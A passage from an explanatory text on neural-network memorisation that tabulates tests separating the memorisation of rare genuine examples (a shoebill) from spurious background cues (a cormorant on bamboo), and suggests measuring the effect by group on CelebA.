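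The memorisation score can't distinguish the shoebill from the cormorant, but other observations could. The table is based on the assumption that the network stored the shoebill's bill and the bamboo in the cormorant example.

| Observation | Shoebill | Cormorant in a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation score | High | High |
| Accuracy on new members of the group after removing the image and retraining | Falls | Barely changes |
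| Prediction for the training image after swapping in a different background of the same type | Stays right | Becomes wrong |
| Prediction by a network trained without the image on equal numbers from each group | Wrong | Right |
| Accuracy on new members after limiting memorisation, with group weights unchanged | Falls | Rises |

The comparison with a network trained on balanced groups is the most useful of these for deciding whether to limit memorisation, because it tests whether the network can learn the label from the rest of the data. Researchers can run it without changing how the original network learns. The comparison would fail if balancing left too few images to learn from, so they should first check that the balanced network does well on new members of the group.

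Feldman and Zhang measured the effect of removing images, but not separately for minority groups. Measuring it by group on CelebA could be particularly informative, because the dataset's blond men probably differ in whether the network needs to memorise them. Some may have an unusual hairstyle or lighting that recurs in only a few other photographs, and the network may need to memorise these. For others, it could learn to recognise the hair colour from photographs of blond women. Limiting memorisation would then lower accuracy on some blond men and raise it on others, and the group's average could stay the same.
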